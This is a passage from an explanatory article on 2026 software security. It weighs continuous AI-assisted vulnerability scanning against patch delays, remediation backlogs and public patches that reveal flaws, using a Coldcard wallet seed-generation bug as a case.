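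All these figures cover only the time before the developers publish a repair, which users still have to install. If users wait a year, attackers don't need AI to find the flaw, because it is already public. Cisco Talos (2026), the security research arm of the network company Cisco, found that halfway through 2026, 46% of the flaws under active attack dated from 2025 or earlier, although companies normally aim to install repairs within 30 to 90 days.

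### Would continuous testing help?

PYMNTS proposed continuous testing as the remedy. The Red Team's work led calle to the same conclusion, that every project should run its own permanent AI audit, and calle said those that had started months earlier were in much better shape.

Cost is no longer a good reason to refuse a search. The Red Team spent about $116 on AI for each project it scanned. It also produced about 16 findings per project, which would take maintainers two working days to deal with at an hour each. Weekly scans would be pointless if zkSecurity is right that the same setup keeps finding the same bugs. It makes more sense to test again when the code changes or a clearly better model or harness comes out, which in 2026 would still have meant every few months.

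The backlog is a more serious objection. A team that can repair five flaws a month gains little from a search that finds fifty, except the chance to choose the worst five, so choosing well matters at least as much as searching more often. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends ranking flaws by evidence of attacks, the system's exposure and the harm a break-in would do to the business, because severity scores alone aren't enough. This works for flaws that attackers already use, but a newly found flaw in a wallet's seed generation would have no record of attacks, and the wallet's developers would have to recognise the danger from the code.

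Wallet makers that publish their source code also publish every repair, and anyone can compare the new version with the old to find the flaw. Trust Wallet's repair was public for five months before its users were warned. If attackers now use AI to read repairs, as Google suspects, a company that finds and fixes more flaws also reveals more flaws to attackers while its customers are still on the old version. A company that tests continuously therefore needs a fast way to reach those customers, which Coinkite didn't have.

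For Coldcard, the benefit would have depended on what the tests covered. The AI review in the spring of 2026 missed the flaw, and more reviews of the same kind might have missed it too.

After the thefts, an independent tester counted how many times the firmware read from the hardware generator. The same test, run before release, would have caught the error before any customer had a weak seed. A company can run such a test automatically before every release, without an AI model. The count is either right or wrong, so nobody has to check a list of doubtful findings. But somebody has to think of the test first. An AI model could help with that if the company asked it which properties of the device its existing tests never check.
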